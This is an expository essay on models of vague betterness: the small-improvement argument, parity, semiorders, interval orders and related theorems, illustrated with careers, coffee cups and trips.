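# Semiorders, interval orders and fuzzy preference relations as models of vague betterness

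## The improved career: what the small-improvement argument shows

Economists, psychologists and philosophers use semiorders, interval orders and fuzzy preference relations as mathematical models of comparisons that the standard model fits badly. The standard model is a complete ranking, in which, for any two options, either one is better or they are tied. In a semiorder, one option is better than another only when its score is higher by more than a fixed threshold. In an interval order, each option has a range of values, and one option is better only when its whole range lies above the other's. A fuzzy preference relation gives the degree, between 0 and 1, to which one option is better than another, rather than a yes or no. Another approach uses several complete rankings, for instance one for each reasonable way of weighing the considerations, and treats one option as better only when it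 ranks higher in all of them.

Much of the philosophical interest in these models comes from examples in which two options are so different that neither seems better, and slightly improving one still does not make it better than the other. Philosophers call the argument from such examples the small-improvement argument. Andersson and Herlitz (2022), in *Value Incommensurability*, describe it as the most influential argument that "better", "worse" and "equally good" do not cover every case.

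### Two careers and $1,000

In *The Possibility of Parity*, Chang (2002) compares a particular career as a corporate lawyer with one as a philosopher. The reader fills in the details to make it as plausible as possible that neither career is better than the other. If the lawyer's salary then rises by $1,000, the legal career is slightly better than it was, but it does not seem to follow that it is better than the philosophical one.

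Every comparison here is in a stated respect, in this case goodness as a career. The argument would fail if the respect changed partway through. Two of Chang's readers suspected that it does, because the extra $1,000 may make the job better only as a legal career. Chang answers with two legal careers, one in public interest law and one in corporate law. A slightly better-paid public interest job need not be a better legal career than the corporate one, and every comparison in this example is of goodness as a legal career.

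Call the legal career A, the same career with $1,000 more A+, and the philosophical career B. The argument then runs as follows.

1. Neither A nor B is better than the other.
2. A+ is better than A.
3. A+ is not better than B.
4. If A and B were equally good, A+ would be better than B.
5. Therefore A and B are not equally good, and none of "better", "worse" and "equally good" holds between them.

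Lines 1 to 3 are judgements about the careers. Line 4 applies a general principle called PI-transitivity (P for "preferred", I for "indifferent"): if x is better than y, and y and z are equally good, then x is better than z. Substituting A+ for x, A for y and B for z gives line 4.

A numerical example shows the conflict with a complete ranking. Suppose the legal career scores 70 and "better" means "has the higher score". The philosophical career is neither better nor worse, so it must also score 70. If the raise lifts the legal career to 70.1, the improved legal career is better than the philosophical one, which contradicts line 3. Any other scores that satisfy lines 1 and 2 also violate line 3.

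Chang's later paper *Hard Choices* (2017) states the principle behind line 4, which is easy to overlook, as a rule about substitution: if two things are equally good in some respect, either can replace the other in any comparison in that respect. Replacing A with B in "A+ is better than A" gives "A+ is better than B". Michael Messerli and Kevin Reuter offered a version which they said needs only the rules of logic, not transitivity. Their version writes "A = B" and then substitutes one letter for the other. Raleigh's *The Argument From Small Improvement is a Red Herring* points out that logic alone permits this only if the sign means that A and B are the same thing. Here it means only that they are equally good, as a law career and a philosophy career might be while remaining different careers. The substitution is therefore a substantive assumption about value, and it entails PI-transitivity.

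### What it could mean that neither is better

Two options are unranked when neither is better than the other, whatever the reason. Equality is one possible reason, and the small-improvement argument is meant to exclude it for A and B. Philosophers disagree about why A and B are unranked if they are not equal.

Ronald de Sousa, who introduced the argument in 1974, described an agent who is indifferent between her virtue and $1,000, and also between her virtue and $1,500, although she prefers $1,500 to $1,000. De Sousa concluded that virtue and the money are incomparable, meaning that no positive comparison holds between them. In 1986, Joseph Raz turned this pattern into a test, on which two options are incomparable if neither is better and something could be better than one without being better than the other. Raz called such options "incommensurable", but that word now often means only that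 two things lack a common unit of measurement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* explains that one of two such things can still be plainly better than the other.

Chang agrees that A is neither better than, worse than nor equal to B, but denies that the two careers are incomparable. On Chang's view they are on a par, and parity is a fourth way of being comparable. Chang argues for this from the example of Mozart and Michelangelo, neither of whom is more creative than the other and who are not equally creative. Chang then imagines a series of sculptors. The first is just like Michelangelo but slightly worse in a single respect, each one after that is slightly worse again, and the last is very bad. Mozart is clearly more creative than the very bad sculptor, so those two are comparable. If one small step in a single respect can never turn a comparable pair into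 an incomparable one, Mozart and Michelangelo are comparable as well. Rabinowicz (2008), in *Value Relations*, points out that this reasoning is open to challenge if "comparable" is vague. It then resembles the paradox in which removing one grain at a time never destroys a heap.

John Broome thinks vagueness is the whole explanation. In the volume that Andersson and Herlitz edited, he compares betterness with redness. Some purples are neither definitely redder than a given reddish orange nor definitely not redder than it. On this view, the judgement that neither career is better is slightly too strong, and it is true only that neither is definitely better. Espinoza (2008), in *The small improvement argument*, makes the related objection that the argument does not distinguish incomparability from the indeterminacy that vague comparatives can produce.

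A more conservative response keeps the complete ranking and gives up the judgements. Donald Regan and Christopher Gowans hold that someone who finds the careers hard to compare can justifiably conclude only that she does not know which is better, or whether they are equal. Chang replies with a case where ignorance is less plausible. Someone tastes a cup of coffee and a cup of jasmine tea and judges that neither tastes better to her. A slightly more fragrant cup of the tea would taste better to her than the first cup of tea, but not better than the coffee. It is hard to see what fact about her own taste she could be missing. *Hard Choices* adds a precaution in an example comparing apple pie with lemon sorbet. Since one dollop of whipped cream might be too small an improvement to notice, the pie can be given two dollops and some cinnamon, so that it is definitely better than before.

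This reply works well for taste but less well for careers, where no one's own judgement settles the matter. Chang concedes that a sceptic could accept the argument about drinks and resist it everywhere else. To address those other cases, Chang imagines an appointments committee that has read everything two philosophers have written, argued about it at length, and concluded that neither shows more talent. The members take themselves to have positive evidence that neither is more talented, not merely to lack evidence in favour of one. The committee could still be wrong, but a defender of hidden rankings then has to explain why careful people make the same mistake so regularly. That seems enough reason to treat the judgements as data, though they remain open to challenge.

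### The argument in reverse

Suppose, then, that lines 1 to 3 are true. It is tempting to conclude at once that some pairs of options have gaps between them. Raleigh argues that this does not follow without further support. The three judgements conflict with two principles taken together: PI-transitivity, and completeness, which requires that of any two options either one is better or they are equally good. The usual argument assumes PI-transitivity and rejects completeness. One can just as well assume completeness and reject PI-transitivity:

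- Neither the legal nor the philosophical career is better, so by completeness they are equally good.
- The improved legal career is better than the original legal career.
- The improved legal career is not better than the philosophical career.
- So one option can be better than a second, the second equal to a third, and the first still not better than the third.

Both arguments are valid and rest on the same judgements about the careers. Anyone who wants the usual conclusion needs a separate reason to trust PI-transitivity more than completeness.

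There may be reasons to give up completeness rather than transitivity. Raleigh reports a weak intuition that transitivity is closer to the ordinary idea of choosing rationally, and quotes the economist Robert Aumann, who in 1962 called completeness perhaps the most questionable axiom of utility theory. The best-known defence of transitivity is the money pump, a series of trades that someone with intransitive preferences accepts one by one and that leaves her worse off than she began. As Raleigh notes, money-pump arguments for transitivity assume completeness, so they do little to settle which of the two to give up.

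Part of the dispute is probably about what "equally good" means. If two careers are equally good only when they contain the same amount of whatever makes a career good, PI-transitivity is very hard to deny. But PI-transitivity can easily fail if "equally good" means only that a chooser would happily take either. De Sousa's agent is equally content with her virtue or $1,000, and with her virtue or $1,500, which is not puzzling as a report of what she would accept. Economists often use "preference" to mean actual choice behaviour, and in that sense the reversed argument is worth taking seriously. It is much less attractive as a claim about value.

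A complete ranking requires both completeness and transitive ties, and anyone who accepts the three judgements has to give up one or the other.

### Small losses and changes that make no difference

A slight change to an option need not be an improvement. In *Small amendment arguments*, Van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens (2024) consider changes that make an option slightly worse, or different but just as good. Every case starts from the judgement that neither A nor B is better than the other. For each kind of change, they identify the exact principle by which the judgements lead to the conclusion that A and B are not equally good.

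| Change to A | Further judgements | Principle needed |
|---|---|---|
| Small improvement, A+ | A+ is better than A, but not better than B | PI-transitivity: if x is better than y, and y and z are equally good, x is better than z |
| Small deterioration, A− | A is better than A−, but B is not better than A− | IP-transitivity: if x and y are equally good, and y is better than z, x is better than z |
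| Neutral variant, A′ | A′ and A are equally good, but one of A′ and B is better than the other | II-transitivity: if x and y are equally good, and y and z are equally good, x and z are equally good |

The deterioration version of the argument adapts Raz's example of a person who could succeed as a lawyer or as a clarinettist. Neither career is better than the other, and we suppose that the musical career is still not better than a slightly less successful legal career. If the two original careers were equally good, IP-transitivity would imply that the musical career is better than the less successful legal one. So the original careers are not equally good.

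The neutral variant involves a music lover who has no strict preference between a 1966 Bayreuth performance of *Tristan und Isolde* and Bob Dylan's first Amsterdam concert of 2009. She finds the first and second Amsterdam concerts equally enjoyable, yet she strictly prefers the second one to the opera, because of a song that Dylan sang only that night. If the first concert and the opera were equal for her, II-transitivity would make the second concert and the opera equal too, and they are not. (One may doubt that the two concerts are really equal for her if one song does so much work. The logic does not depend on this example.)

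All three principles hold if "at least as good as" is transitive, so anyone who accepts full transitivity can use any version of the argument, while others must say which principle they accept. If A and B are not equally good, they satisfy the matching principle trivially, because it applies only to ties.

Van Hees and colleagues then consider a weaker conclusion, that there is a gap somewhere among the three options, without locating it. The condition for this is Suzumura consistency, named after the economist Kotaro Suzumura. It rules out any chain in which each option is at least as good as the next while the last is strictly better than the first. If a relation meets this condition, every small-amendment case contains a gap. Conversely, if such a case contains a gap, the relation over its three options meets the condition.

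What happens without it? The career case has a perfectly coherent description with no gaps:

- A+ is better than A.
- A and B are equally good.
- A+ and B are equally good.

Every pair of options is comparable, so the relation is complete. It is also acyclic, meaning that no series of "better than" steps leads back to its starting point, because the only such step is from A to A+. The same holds for deteriorations and neutral variants. In all three kinds of case, neither A nor B is better than the other, so the three options cannot form a cycle of strict betterness. Van Hees and colleagues conclude that the judgements alone do not establish incompleteness. The judgements do not even show that choosing the best option is impossible, since on the description just given, A+ and B are each at least as good as every other option.

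On the complete description, the original legal career is at least as good as the philosophical career, which is at least as good as the improved legal career, which is strictly better than the original. Suzumura consistency rules out such cycles, and van Hees and colleagues connect the condition with protection against money pumps. They conclude, somewhat surprisingly, that small amendments may threaten rational choice only if the underlying relation is complete. This is a reason to prefer the description with gaps, but it rests on a view about how a chooser ought to behave, not on the judgements about careers.

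A strict partial order is a betterness relation that is transitive and never holds in both directions, but may leave options unranked. In the career case, the only fact about what is better is that A+ is better than A, both in such an order and in the complete description. The two differ only over whether to call the other pairs ties. An order with a fixed threshold, of the kind the mathematical psychologist R. Duncan Luce introduced in 1956, is a strict partial order with extra restrictions, and its unranked pairs are usually read as ties. Testing whether those restrictions are acceptable requires cases with more structure than three options and one improvement.

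### Patterns that separate the models

The single improvement pattern is the career case, in which A+ is better than A and B is unranked with both. Chang assumes that A+ is not better than B, but does not explicitly assume that B is not better than A+. This follows from the other premises, because if B were better than A+, it would also be better than A by the transitivity of "better than", and it is not.

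The repeated improvement pattern adds a further raise. A, A+ and A++ are successively better, while B is unranked with all three. If $1,000 does not make the legal career better than the philosophical one, it would be odd if a second $1,000 always did. The pattern requires only that there can be more than one definite improvement before a raise makes A better than B. This is compatible with Chang's assumption that, for at least some pairs, enough extra dollars will eventually make one option better.

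In the two-way improvement pattern, A+ is better than A and B+ is better than B, but A+ is not better than B and B+ is not better than A. Rabinowicz illustrates it with a trip to Australia and a trip to South Africa, each available with or without a $100 bonus. The bonus improves either trip, but not enough to make it better than the other trip without the bonus. If "better than" is transitive, it follows that neither trip is better than the other in any combination of bonuses. For example, if Australia with the bonus were better than South Africa with the bonus, it would also be better than South Africa without it, which the case rules out.

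These three patterns concern which pairs are unranked. A further demand concerns where the unranked pairs stop. Chang imagines adding dollars to an option, or taking them away, one at a time. With enough added it is better than its rival, and with enough removed it is worse. Chang's premise is that a single dollar cannot take it from worse to better. Suppose there were a salary at which the two careers were exactly equal. Fifty cents more would make the legal career better and fifty cents less would make it worse, so a difference of one dollar would separate worse from better. Hence there must be a stretch of salaries where the careers are neither better, worse nor equal. (This version relies on transitivity across ties as well, so Raleigh's reversal applies to it too.)

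That premise rules out a one-dollar jump from worse to better, but not one from unranked to better. Suppose a raise of $1,000 leaves the legal career unranked with the philosophical one, and a raise of $60,000 makes it clearly better. It is hard to believe that some particular raise, perhaps $23,418, is enough when $23,417 is not. The fourth demand on a model is that the boundary of "better than B" should not be sharp in this way. Accepting this demand does not require Broome's view that vagueness explains everything. When Broome draws the rival picture, in which some options are definitely neither better, worse nor equal, the zone of these options still has a vague border on each side.

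## Luce's coffee cups: orders with a fixed threshold

Luce (1956), in *Semiorders and a Theory of Utility Discrimination*, illustrated a fixed threshold with coffee. He imagined someone who prefers a cup with one cube of sugar to a cup with five, and who is given 401 cups. The first contains one cube, and each cup after that contains a hundredth of a cube more than the one before, so the final cup contains five. She is indifferent between any cup and the next because she cannot taste a difference of a hundredth of a cube. If indifference were transitive, she would also be indifferent between the first cup and the final one, but she prefers the first.

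The English economist W. E. Armstrong had described a similar series in 1939. It starts with some combination of bread and cheese, and a little cheese is repeatedly replaced with bread. A consumer can be indifferent to every single replacement and still like the last combination clearly more or clearly less than the first. Aggio (2025), in *Um desenvolvimento desviante na teoria da escolha*, traces the idea to Armstrong's training in psychology at Cambridge. Armstrong was criticising the theory of John Hicks and Roy Allen, in which options have the same utility whenever a consumer is indifferent between them. If that were true, the first and last combinations would have the same utility, and she could not prefer either one. Earlier writers had come close to the point. In 1909 Vilfredo Pareto compared human perception to a balance that does not register very small differences in weight, and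 in 1936 Nicholas Georgescu-Roegen discussed intransitive indifference and a "psychological threshold", in work that Armstrong did not know.

Armstrong thought that intransitive indifference could only be explained by people's inability to recognise small inequalities. This explanation is very plausible for sugar but much less so for the careers, since people can easily tell a career in law from one in philosophy.

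### The threshold rule and its axioms

Let u(x) be the score of option x, and let the threshold be 1. Then x is better than y exactly when u(x) > u(y) + 1, and two options are unranked when their scores differ by 1 or less. The choice of 1 is arbitrary, because multiplying all the scores by ten and raising the threshold to 10 gives the same betterness relation.

Suppose that Luce's coffee drinker notices a difference only when two cups are more than 20 places apart, and that she always prefers the less sweet of two cups she can tell apart. If we number the cups from 0 to 400, we can give cup i the score −i/20. Then cups 0 and 20 are unranked, and so are cups 20 and 40, but cup 0 is better than cup 40.

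People are not equally sensitive at every level, but a fixed threshold can still represent their judgements if the scores are scaled suitably. According to Weber's law, a result from nineteenth-century psychology, the smallest noticeable difference is a constant proportion of the starting amount. Someone who needs an extra 10 grams to notice a change from 100 grams needs an extra 100 to notice a change from 1,000. If the scores are logarithms of the weights, both changes have the same size, log 1.1, so a single threshold is enough. Luce's own theory allowed the noticeable difference to vary with the level of utility.

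One can also define a semiorder without mentioning scores. Scott and Suppes (1958), in *Foundational Aspects of Theories of Measurement*, simplified Luce's axioms to three, which must hold for any options x, y, z and w:

1. x is not better than itself.
2. If x is better than y, and z is better than w, then x is better than w or z is better than y.
3. If z is better than x, and x is better than y, then z is better than w or w is better than y.

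The threshold rule satisfies these axioms. In the second axiom, x is more than 1 above y and z is more than 1 above w, so the two differences add up to more than 2. The differences x − w and z − y have the same sum, so at least one of them must exceed 1. In the third, z is more than 2 above y. Wherever w falls, w − y and z − w add up to more than 2, so at least one of them must exceed 1.

The first two axioms also make "better than" transitive. If x is better than y and y is better than z, the second axiom implies that x is better than z or y is better than itself. The first axiom rules out y being better than itself, so x is better than z. Every semiorder is therefore a strict partial order.

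### Recovering the scores

Scott and Suppes proved the converse for finite sets of options. If a betterness relation satisfies the three axioms, there are scores that reproduce it exactly with a threshold of 1. Their proof shows how to find the scores, and the career case is small enough to work through. In that case, the better-paid legal career (A+) is better than the original one (A), and the philosophical career (B) is unranked with both.

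The first step is to line the options up. One option goes at least as high in the line as another if it is better than everything that the other is better than, and if everything better than it is also better than the other. B goes above A, because A+ is better than A but not better than B. A+ goes above B, because A+ is better than something and B is not. So the line, from the bottom, is A, B, A+. The axioms ensure that any two options have a definite order in this line or share a place. (Every semiorder therefore contains a complete ranking, which becomes important once someone has to choose from a menu.)

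The second step assigns scores from the bottom up. A new option must score more than 1 above every option it is better than, and at most 1 above the others below it. Usually, only two earlier scores matter, those of the highest option that the new one is better than and the option just above that. Scott and Suppes take a weighted average of these two scores and add 1. For the option in position i, counting the bottom as position 0, the higher score has weight i/(i + 1) and the lower one has weight 1/(i + 1). The increasing weight on the higher score keeps the scores rising along the line. An option that is not better than anything scores i/(i + 1), and one that is better than everything below it scores well above the rest.

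In the career case, A scores 0 and B scores 1/2. A+ is in position 2 and its two neighbours are A and B, so it scores (2/3 × 1/2) + (1/3 × 0) + 1 = 4/3. That is more than 1 above A but only 5/6 above B, so A+ is correctly ranked as better than A but not better than B.

The scores 0, 0.6 and 1.2 would produce the same betterness relation. Scores represent which careers are better than which, but they do not measure how good each career is, because very different sets of scores can produce the same relation. Armstrong had proposed a utility function in which differences in utility have definite ratios. Georgescu-Roegen objected that intransitive indifference does not require so strong a function, and Armstrong replied that the proposal also rested on other empirical facts.

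The theorem does not extend to all infinite sets. Bouyssou and Pirlot (2021) explain in *Unit representation of semiorders I* that a constant threshold is incompatible with an endless series of improvements that has an upper bound. For example, if "better" means "larger", the relation satisfies all three axioms on the numbers 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on, together with the number 1. But each number in the series would have to score more than 1 above the one before it, so no finite score for the number 1 could be higher than all of their scores. The finite theorem is enough for a list of careers or job offers.

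### The careers with a threshold of 1

A semiorder fits the single improvement pattern. Suppose the threshold is 1, and A scores 0, B scores 0.6 and A+ scores 1.2. A+ is better than A because their scores differ by more than 1. B is unranked with both because its score differs from each of theirs by only 0.6. In a complete ranking, B had to share A's score, but a semiorder lets their scores differ by up to 1 while leaving them unranked.

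A fixed threshold cannot represent the repeated improvement pattern, in which B is unranked with A++ as well as with A and A+. Options unranked with B score within 1 of it, so they all lie in a range of width 2. But A+ is more than 1 above A, and A++ is more than 1 above A+, so A and A++ are more than 2 apart and cannot both be unranked with B. The third axiom gives the same result without numbers. Since A++ is better than A+ and A+ is better than A, either A++ is better than B or B is better than A. Changing the threshold makes no difference, because the range is always two thresholds wide and two definite improvements always add up to more than that.

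Dollar amounts show how restrictive this is. Suppose that every raise of $1,000 makes the legal career better, and that the salaries at which it is unranked with the philosophical career form an unbroken range. The range cannot contain three salaries spaced $1,000 apart, so it is at most $2,000 wide. If the careers are unranked when the lawyer earns $80,000, the legal career must be better by the time she earns $82,000. That is very hard to accept about two careers that differ in almost every respect.

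A higher threshold would widen the range, but many pay raises would then stop being improvements. If the careers are unranked at every salary from $80,000 to $110,000, then at least one of the two raises, from $80,000 to $95,000 or from $95,000 to $110,000, does not make the legal career better.

This seems to me the more serious problem, because it affects easy comparisons. Imagine two legal jobs with the same hours, colleagues and prospects, one of which pays $1,000 more. The better-paid job is better in one respect and worse in none. But if the extra money adds only 0.05 to its score, the threshold rule leaves the two jobs unranked. A coffee drinker can reasonably disregard a hundredth of a cube of sugar, but anyone can see a $1,000 difference in the contract. The rule therefore conflicts with the second line of the small-improvement argument, that A+ is better than A, which was supposed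 to be easy to accept.

An obvious repair is to count x as better than y if its score exceeds y's by more than the threshold, or if x is better in some respect and worse in none. As long as such improvements never lower the score, the resulting relation is a strict partial order. It also allows B to stay unranked through several small raises in a row, which violates the third axiom, so the relation is not a semiorder.

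The second axiom rules out the two-way improvement pattern. If A+ is better than A and B+ is better than B, the axiom requires that A+ be better than B or that B+ be better than A. Interval orders also satisfy this axiom, but they need not satisfy the third.

A fixed threshold also creates a sharp cutoff. If B scores 0.6, a legal career that scores 1.6 is unranked with B, and one that scores 1.61 is better. The threshold rule therefore replaces the one exact salary at which the careers tie with two, one where the legal career stops being worse and another where it starts being better. The psychologists' just noticeable difference was statistical, since near the limit a person might detect a difference on some trials and miss it on others. Suzuki (2010), in *Prolegomena to Threshold Utility Maximiser's Preference Logic*, quotes Luce's description of semiorders as a "non-statistical" counterpart,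 and this simplification removes most of the blur at the threshold.

### Are unranked options equally good?

The scores determine which options are unranked, but not what it means for them to be unranked. Bouyssou and Pirlot follow a common practice and define a semiorder through "at least as good as", which they require to be complete, so every unranked pair is a tie. For the careers, this gives the description without gaps from the previous section, in which A and A+ are tied with B and PI-transitivity fails.

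Intransitive indifference is not very strange as an account of what people prefer. Suzuki treats threshold preferences as a case of bounded rationality, Herbert Simon's term for how people with limited powers of discrimination and calculation actually choose. In Suzuki's logic, 400 statements of indifference between neighbouring cups do not imply indifference between the first and the last. Armstrong also distinguished indifference from equality, arguing in a 1951 paper on welfare that someone can be indifferent between two options that give them slightly different amounts of well-being.

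Suppose Pareto's balance tips when one pan is more than a gram heavier than the other, and otherwise stays level. It stays level with objects of 10 and 10.6 grams, and with objects of 10.6 and 11.2 grams, but tips with objects of 10 and 11.2 grams. The relation "the balance stays level" is therefore intransitive, even though "has the same weight as" is transitive.

If x is heavier than y, and y and z are equally heavy, then x is heavier than z. John Broome holds that the same goes for "better", because this pattern, transitivity through equality, belongs to the logic of comparatives. Preferences may be different, because whether someone's preferences follow this pattern is partly a question of psychology. Luce's cups would then be a counterexample to a theory about preference and would have no bearing on the logic of "better".

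But if one cup tastes better to someone only when she can taste the difference, neighbouring cups do seem to taste equally good to her, which would make ties in this kind of goodness intransitive. A defender of Broome can answer that equality requires more than tasting the same side by side. If she can taste only differences of more than 20 places, cups 20 and 21 taste the same to her when compared directly, but cup 0 tastes better to her than cup 21 and not better than cup 20. Cups 20 and 21 therefore cannot replace each other in every comparison, so they are not quite equal. I find this answer convincing for the cups, but it relies on their lying along a single scale, which the two careers do not.

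Hsieh (2005), in *Equality, Clumpiness and Incomparability*, defends a version of the tie reading for value itself. Hsieh argues that the values we use to compare things can be "clumpy", and that we don't need a fourth relation such as parity for hard comparisons. Chang (2005), in *Parity, Interval Value, and Choice*, takes the proposal to be that two things are equally good when they belong to the same clump of value. A, B and A+ can all be in one clump, although A+ is better than A. Chang replies, "This is not equality as we know it." Ordinary equality obeys PI-transitivity.

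Hsieh could say that each comparison has its own degree of precision, so that A+ is better than A on a fine scale, while A+ and B are equally good on a coarse one. Chang objects that this invalidates inferences that ought to hold. If Mozart is more creative than Salieri, and Salieri is more creative than a very bad sculptor, then Mozart is more creative than the sculptor. It should not matter that we can compare two musicians more precisely than a musician and a sculptor.

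This objection has limits, because clumps with different degrees of precision need not disrupt chains of "better than", provided that the fine scale fits inside the coarse one. Suppose a school compares essays by mark within a subject but only by grade across subjects, and marks from 60 to 69 earn the same grade. History essays with 62, 64 and 66 are successively better, and a philosophy essay with 65 has the same grade as all three. Chang's inference about Mozart holds here, because if one history essay has a higher mark than a second, and the second has a higher grade than a philosophy essay, the first also has a higher grade than the philosophy essay.

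The essays also fit the repeated improvement pattern, so this arrangement is not a semiorder. In a semiorder, the range of options unranked with a given option is centred on that option's score, whereas grades have fixed borders, so a history essay can improve from 60 to 69 without becoming better than a philosophy essay in the same grade. The drawback is that a single extra mark, from 69 to 70, makes it better.

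Chang's first objection still applies. The philosophy essay has the same grade as the history essay with 62. The history essay with 64 is better than the one with 62, but not better than the philosophy essay. If we call essays with the same grade "equally good", we cannot substitute one for another in comparisons. Hsieh (2007), in *Is incomparability a problem for anyone?*, remarks that many people would think a fourth relation does not justify giving up the transitivity of "at least as good as". Treating A as tied with B, and B as tied with A+, also gives up that transitivity. Peterson (2007), in *Parity, Clumpiness and Rational Choice*, adds that clumps leave an agent open to a money pump, given a few premises about how value guides choice.

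If unranked options are not equally good, a semiorder can still record which pairs are unranked. But limited discrimination then no longer explains why they are unranked, and a defender of the model needs another reason to think that a single fixed threshold applies to every comparison.

### From "tall" to "better"

Semiorders also apply to vague language. Van Rooij and Kochari (2019), in *Grounding a Pragmatic Theory of Vagueness on Experimental Data*, discuss the principle of tolerance, which says that if one person is tall and another is very similar in height, the second person is tall too. If a row of people starts with someone tall and each person is very slightly shorter than the one before, the principle implies that even the shortest is tall, which is a version of the sorites, or paradox of the heap. If "similar in height" means "within a certain threshold", it is the unranked relation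 of a semiorder, and it is intransitive in the same way as indifference between the cups.

One solution, which van Rooij has defended, keeps the principle of tolerance and restricts when people can appropriately use the adjective. "Tall" divides a group properly only if there is a significant gap between the shortest person who counts as tall and the tallest person who does not. Luce's 401 cups have no such gap, so "sweet" cannot divide them. If we remove cups 51 to 349, "sweet" can divide the remaining cups, which are the first 51 and the last 51. No sweet cup is then similar to one that is not sweet, so tolerance holds for these cups without contradiction.

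The comparative seems to behave differently. Following the linguist Christopher Kennedy, van Rooij and Kochari distinguish "John is taller than Mary" from "Compared to Mary, John is tall". Any difference in height should make the first sentence true, while the second requires a significant gap. In one experiment, they showed 24 speakers of American English pictures of four objects and asked whether a sentence such as "The grey box is big" or "The grey box is bigger than the orange ones" was a suitable description. They varied the size of the largest other object relative to the one described.

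| Largest other object, relative to the one described | Accepted "big", "tall", etc. | Accepted "bigger", "taller", etc. |
|---|---|---|
| 7/12 | 99% | 100% |
| 9/12 | 99% | 100% |
| 11/12 | 97% | 96% |
| Same size | 37% | 0% |

As expected, nearly everyone accepted the comparative when there was a difference, and nobody did when there was none. The results give less support to the idea that "big" needs a gap. A difference of one twelfth was enough for almost everyone, and over a third of the responses accepted "big" with no difference. The smallest difference in the experiment may have been larger than any gap the word requires.

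If "better" works like other comparatives, such as "taller", it should not need a minimum gap either. A slightly better-paid job that is otherwise the same is a better job, even if nobody would call it good compared with the other. The threshold rule seems closer to "clearly better", or to "good compared with that one", than to plain "better".

The comparison with "taller" does not show how a legal career compares with a philosophical one. The hypotheses that van Rooij and Kochari tested concern adjectives with a single dimension, such as height or length, but the goodness of a career has many. A+ differs from A only in salary, so any difference should count. But a much larger difference in salary may not be enough to decide between either of them and B. A single threshold cannot be both negligible for the first comparison and large for the second.

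## Two trips and a $100 bonus: values as intervals

A fixed threshold applies the same margin of imprecision to every comparison. The margin can vary if each option has a range of values instead of a single score. The philosopher Joshua Gert proposed such a model in *Value and Parity* (2004), a reply to Chang's article on parity. Gert bases these ranges on an account of what "better" means. One option is better than another if rationality requires anyone familiar with both to prefer it, and two options are equally good if rationality requires indifference. In hard cases, rationality permits more than one preference.

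Rabinowicz (2007), in *Modeling parity and incomparability*, quotes the distinction behind this account: the choices a person is disposed to make reveal what she prefers, while those she is disposed to regard as rationally permissible reveal what she values. A traveller who prefers Australia to South Africa may find the opposite preference just as reasonable, so she need not think Australia is the better trip.

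Gert also assumes that preferences for an option have a measurable strength, and that the permissible strengths form an interval. Suppose the interval is [10, 40] for a trip to Australia and [5, 30] for a trip to South Africa. A traveller may want both trips with strength 20, which makes her indifferent between them. She may also want Australia with strength 30 and South Africa with strength 10, or the other way round. All these attitudes are permissible, so neither trip is better and they are not equally good.

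Under Gert's Range Rule, x is better than y exactly when the lowest permissible strength of preference for x is greater than the highest for y. If a trip to a nearby lake has the interval [5, 9], Australia is better, because even the weakest permissible preference for Australia is stronger than the strongest one for the lake. Rabinowicz points out that the rule requires less measurement than Gert assumes, since it depends only on which of two strengths is greater, not by how much.

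Gert hoped to explain hard cases without adding a fourth relation to "better", "worse" and "equally good". Rabinowicz and Chang reply that his account already includes one, since options with overlapping intervals can be comparable without standing in any of the three relations. Chang adds that defining parity in more basic terms would not eliminate it, just as defining colours by wavelength does not make red any less of a colour.

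Chang also objects that Gert's definition of "better" makes satisficing incoherent. Satisficing is the view that it is sometimes reasonable to choose an option that is good enough over the best one. Rabinowicz answers with Michael Slote's example of a hotel manager who gives a poor family an ordinary room instead of the presidential suite. The suite is better as accommodation, but the room may serve equally well as shelter, which is what the family needs. The intervals do not depend on Gert's definition. Chang reads them as the values that an item can permissibly take, so a meal's deliciousness might be [3, 5].

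### Interval orders

A betterness relation is an interval order if some assignment of intervals reproduces it under the Range Rule. A semiorder is an interval order whose intervals can all have the same length. With a threshold of 1, an option that scores u has the interval [u, u + 1]. In the career example, the original legal career has the interval [0, 1], the philosophical career [0.6, 1.6] and the better-paid legal career [1.2, 2.2]. The third interval lies entirely above the first, and the second overlaps both.

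In 1970 Peter Fishburn proved that a strict partial order is an interval order exactly when it meets the following condition for any options a, b, c and d:

- If a is better than b, and c is better than d, then a is better than d or c is better than b.

Boyadzhiyska, Isaak and Trenk (2017), in *A Simple Proof Characterizing Interval Orders with Interval Lengths*, note that Norbert Wiener had anticipated the theorem in 1914. Mirkin proved it independently, according to *Interval orders and reverse mathematics*. The theorem's condition is the second semiorder axiom. The theorem also covers countably infinite sets, including 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on together with 1, which a fixed threshold could not represent. Each of these numbers can have a zero-length interval at its own position.

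This condition guarantees that suitable intervals exist. If we list everything that each option is better than, then of any two lists, one must contain the other. Otherwise, some b would be on a's list but not on c's, and some d would be on c's list but not on a's, which the condition rules out. *Counting Self-Dual Interval Orders* (2011) describes how to turn this nesting into intervals. The different lists form a series from shortest to longest, and an option's position in the series is the lower end of its interval. The lists of what each option is worse than form another series, from longest to shortest, and the option's position there is the upper end.

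The repeated improvement pattern is a simple example. Suppose a trip to Australia comes with no bonus, a $100 bonus or a $200 bonus, and a trip to South Africa is unranked against all three.

| Trip | Better than | Worse than | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | nothing | Australia with $100 or $200 | [1, 1] |
| Australia with $100 | Australia | Australia with $200 | [2, 2] |
| Australia with $200 | Australia with $100 or no bonus | nothing | [3, 3] |
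| South Africa | nothing | nothing | [1, 3] |

The South African interval overlaps all three Australian ones, which lie one above another. No semiorder can represent these four trips.

### How many improvements fit

The number of successive improvements that can all be unranked with a single option depends on how much the intervals differ in length. Boyadzhiyska and colleagues give a short proof of another of Fishburn's theorems, about intervals with lengths between 1 and a whole number k. Such intervals can represent an interval order exactly when no option is unranked with every member of a series of k + 2 options, each better than the last.

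Suppose South Africa were unranked with k + 2 successively better trips. The worst and best trips need only touch the South African interval, but the k trips in between must fit entirely inside it, with gaps between them. Each is at least 1 long, so the South African interval would have to be longer than k, the maximum length. South Africa can therefore be unranked with at most k + 1 successively better trips. When k is 1, all the intervals have the same length and the limit is two, as in a semiorder.

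This removes the difficulty about salaries. Suppose a philosophical career is unranked with a legal career at every salary from $80,000 to $110,000, and each $1,000 raise improves the legal career. In steps of $1,000 there are 31 such salaries, so the philosophical career needs an interval more than 29 times as long as the shortest interval among the legal careers, which the model allows. Boyadzhiyska and colleagues also describe an efficient algorithm that, given a set of betterness judgements, either constructs intervals within the chosen limits or finds a group of options that makes this impossible.

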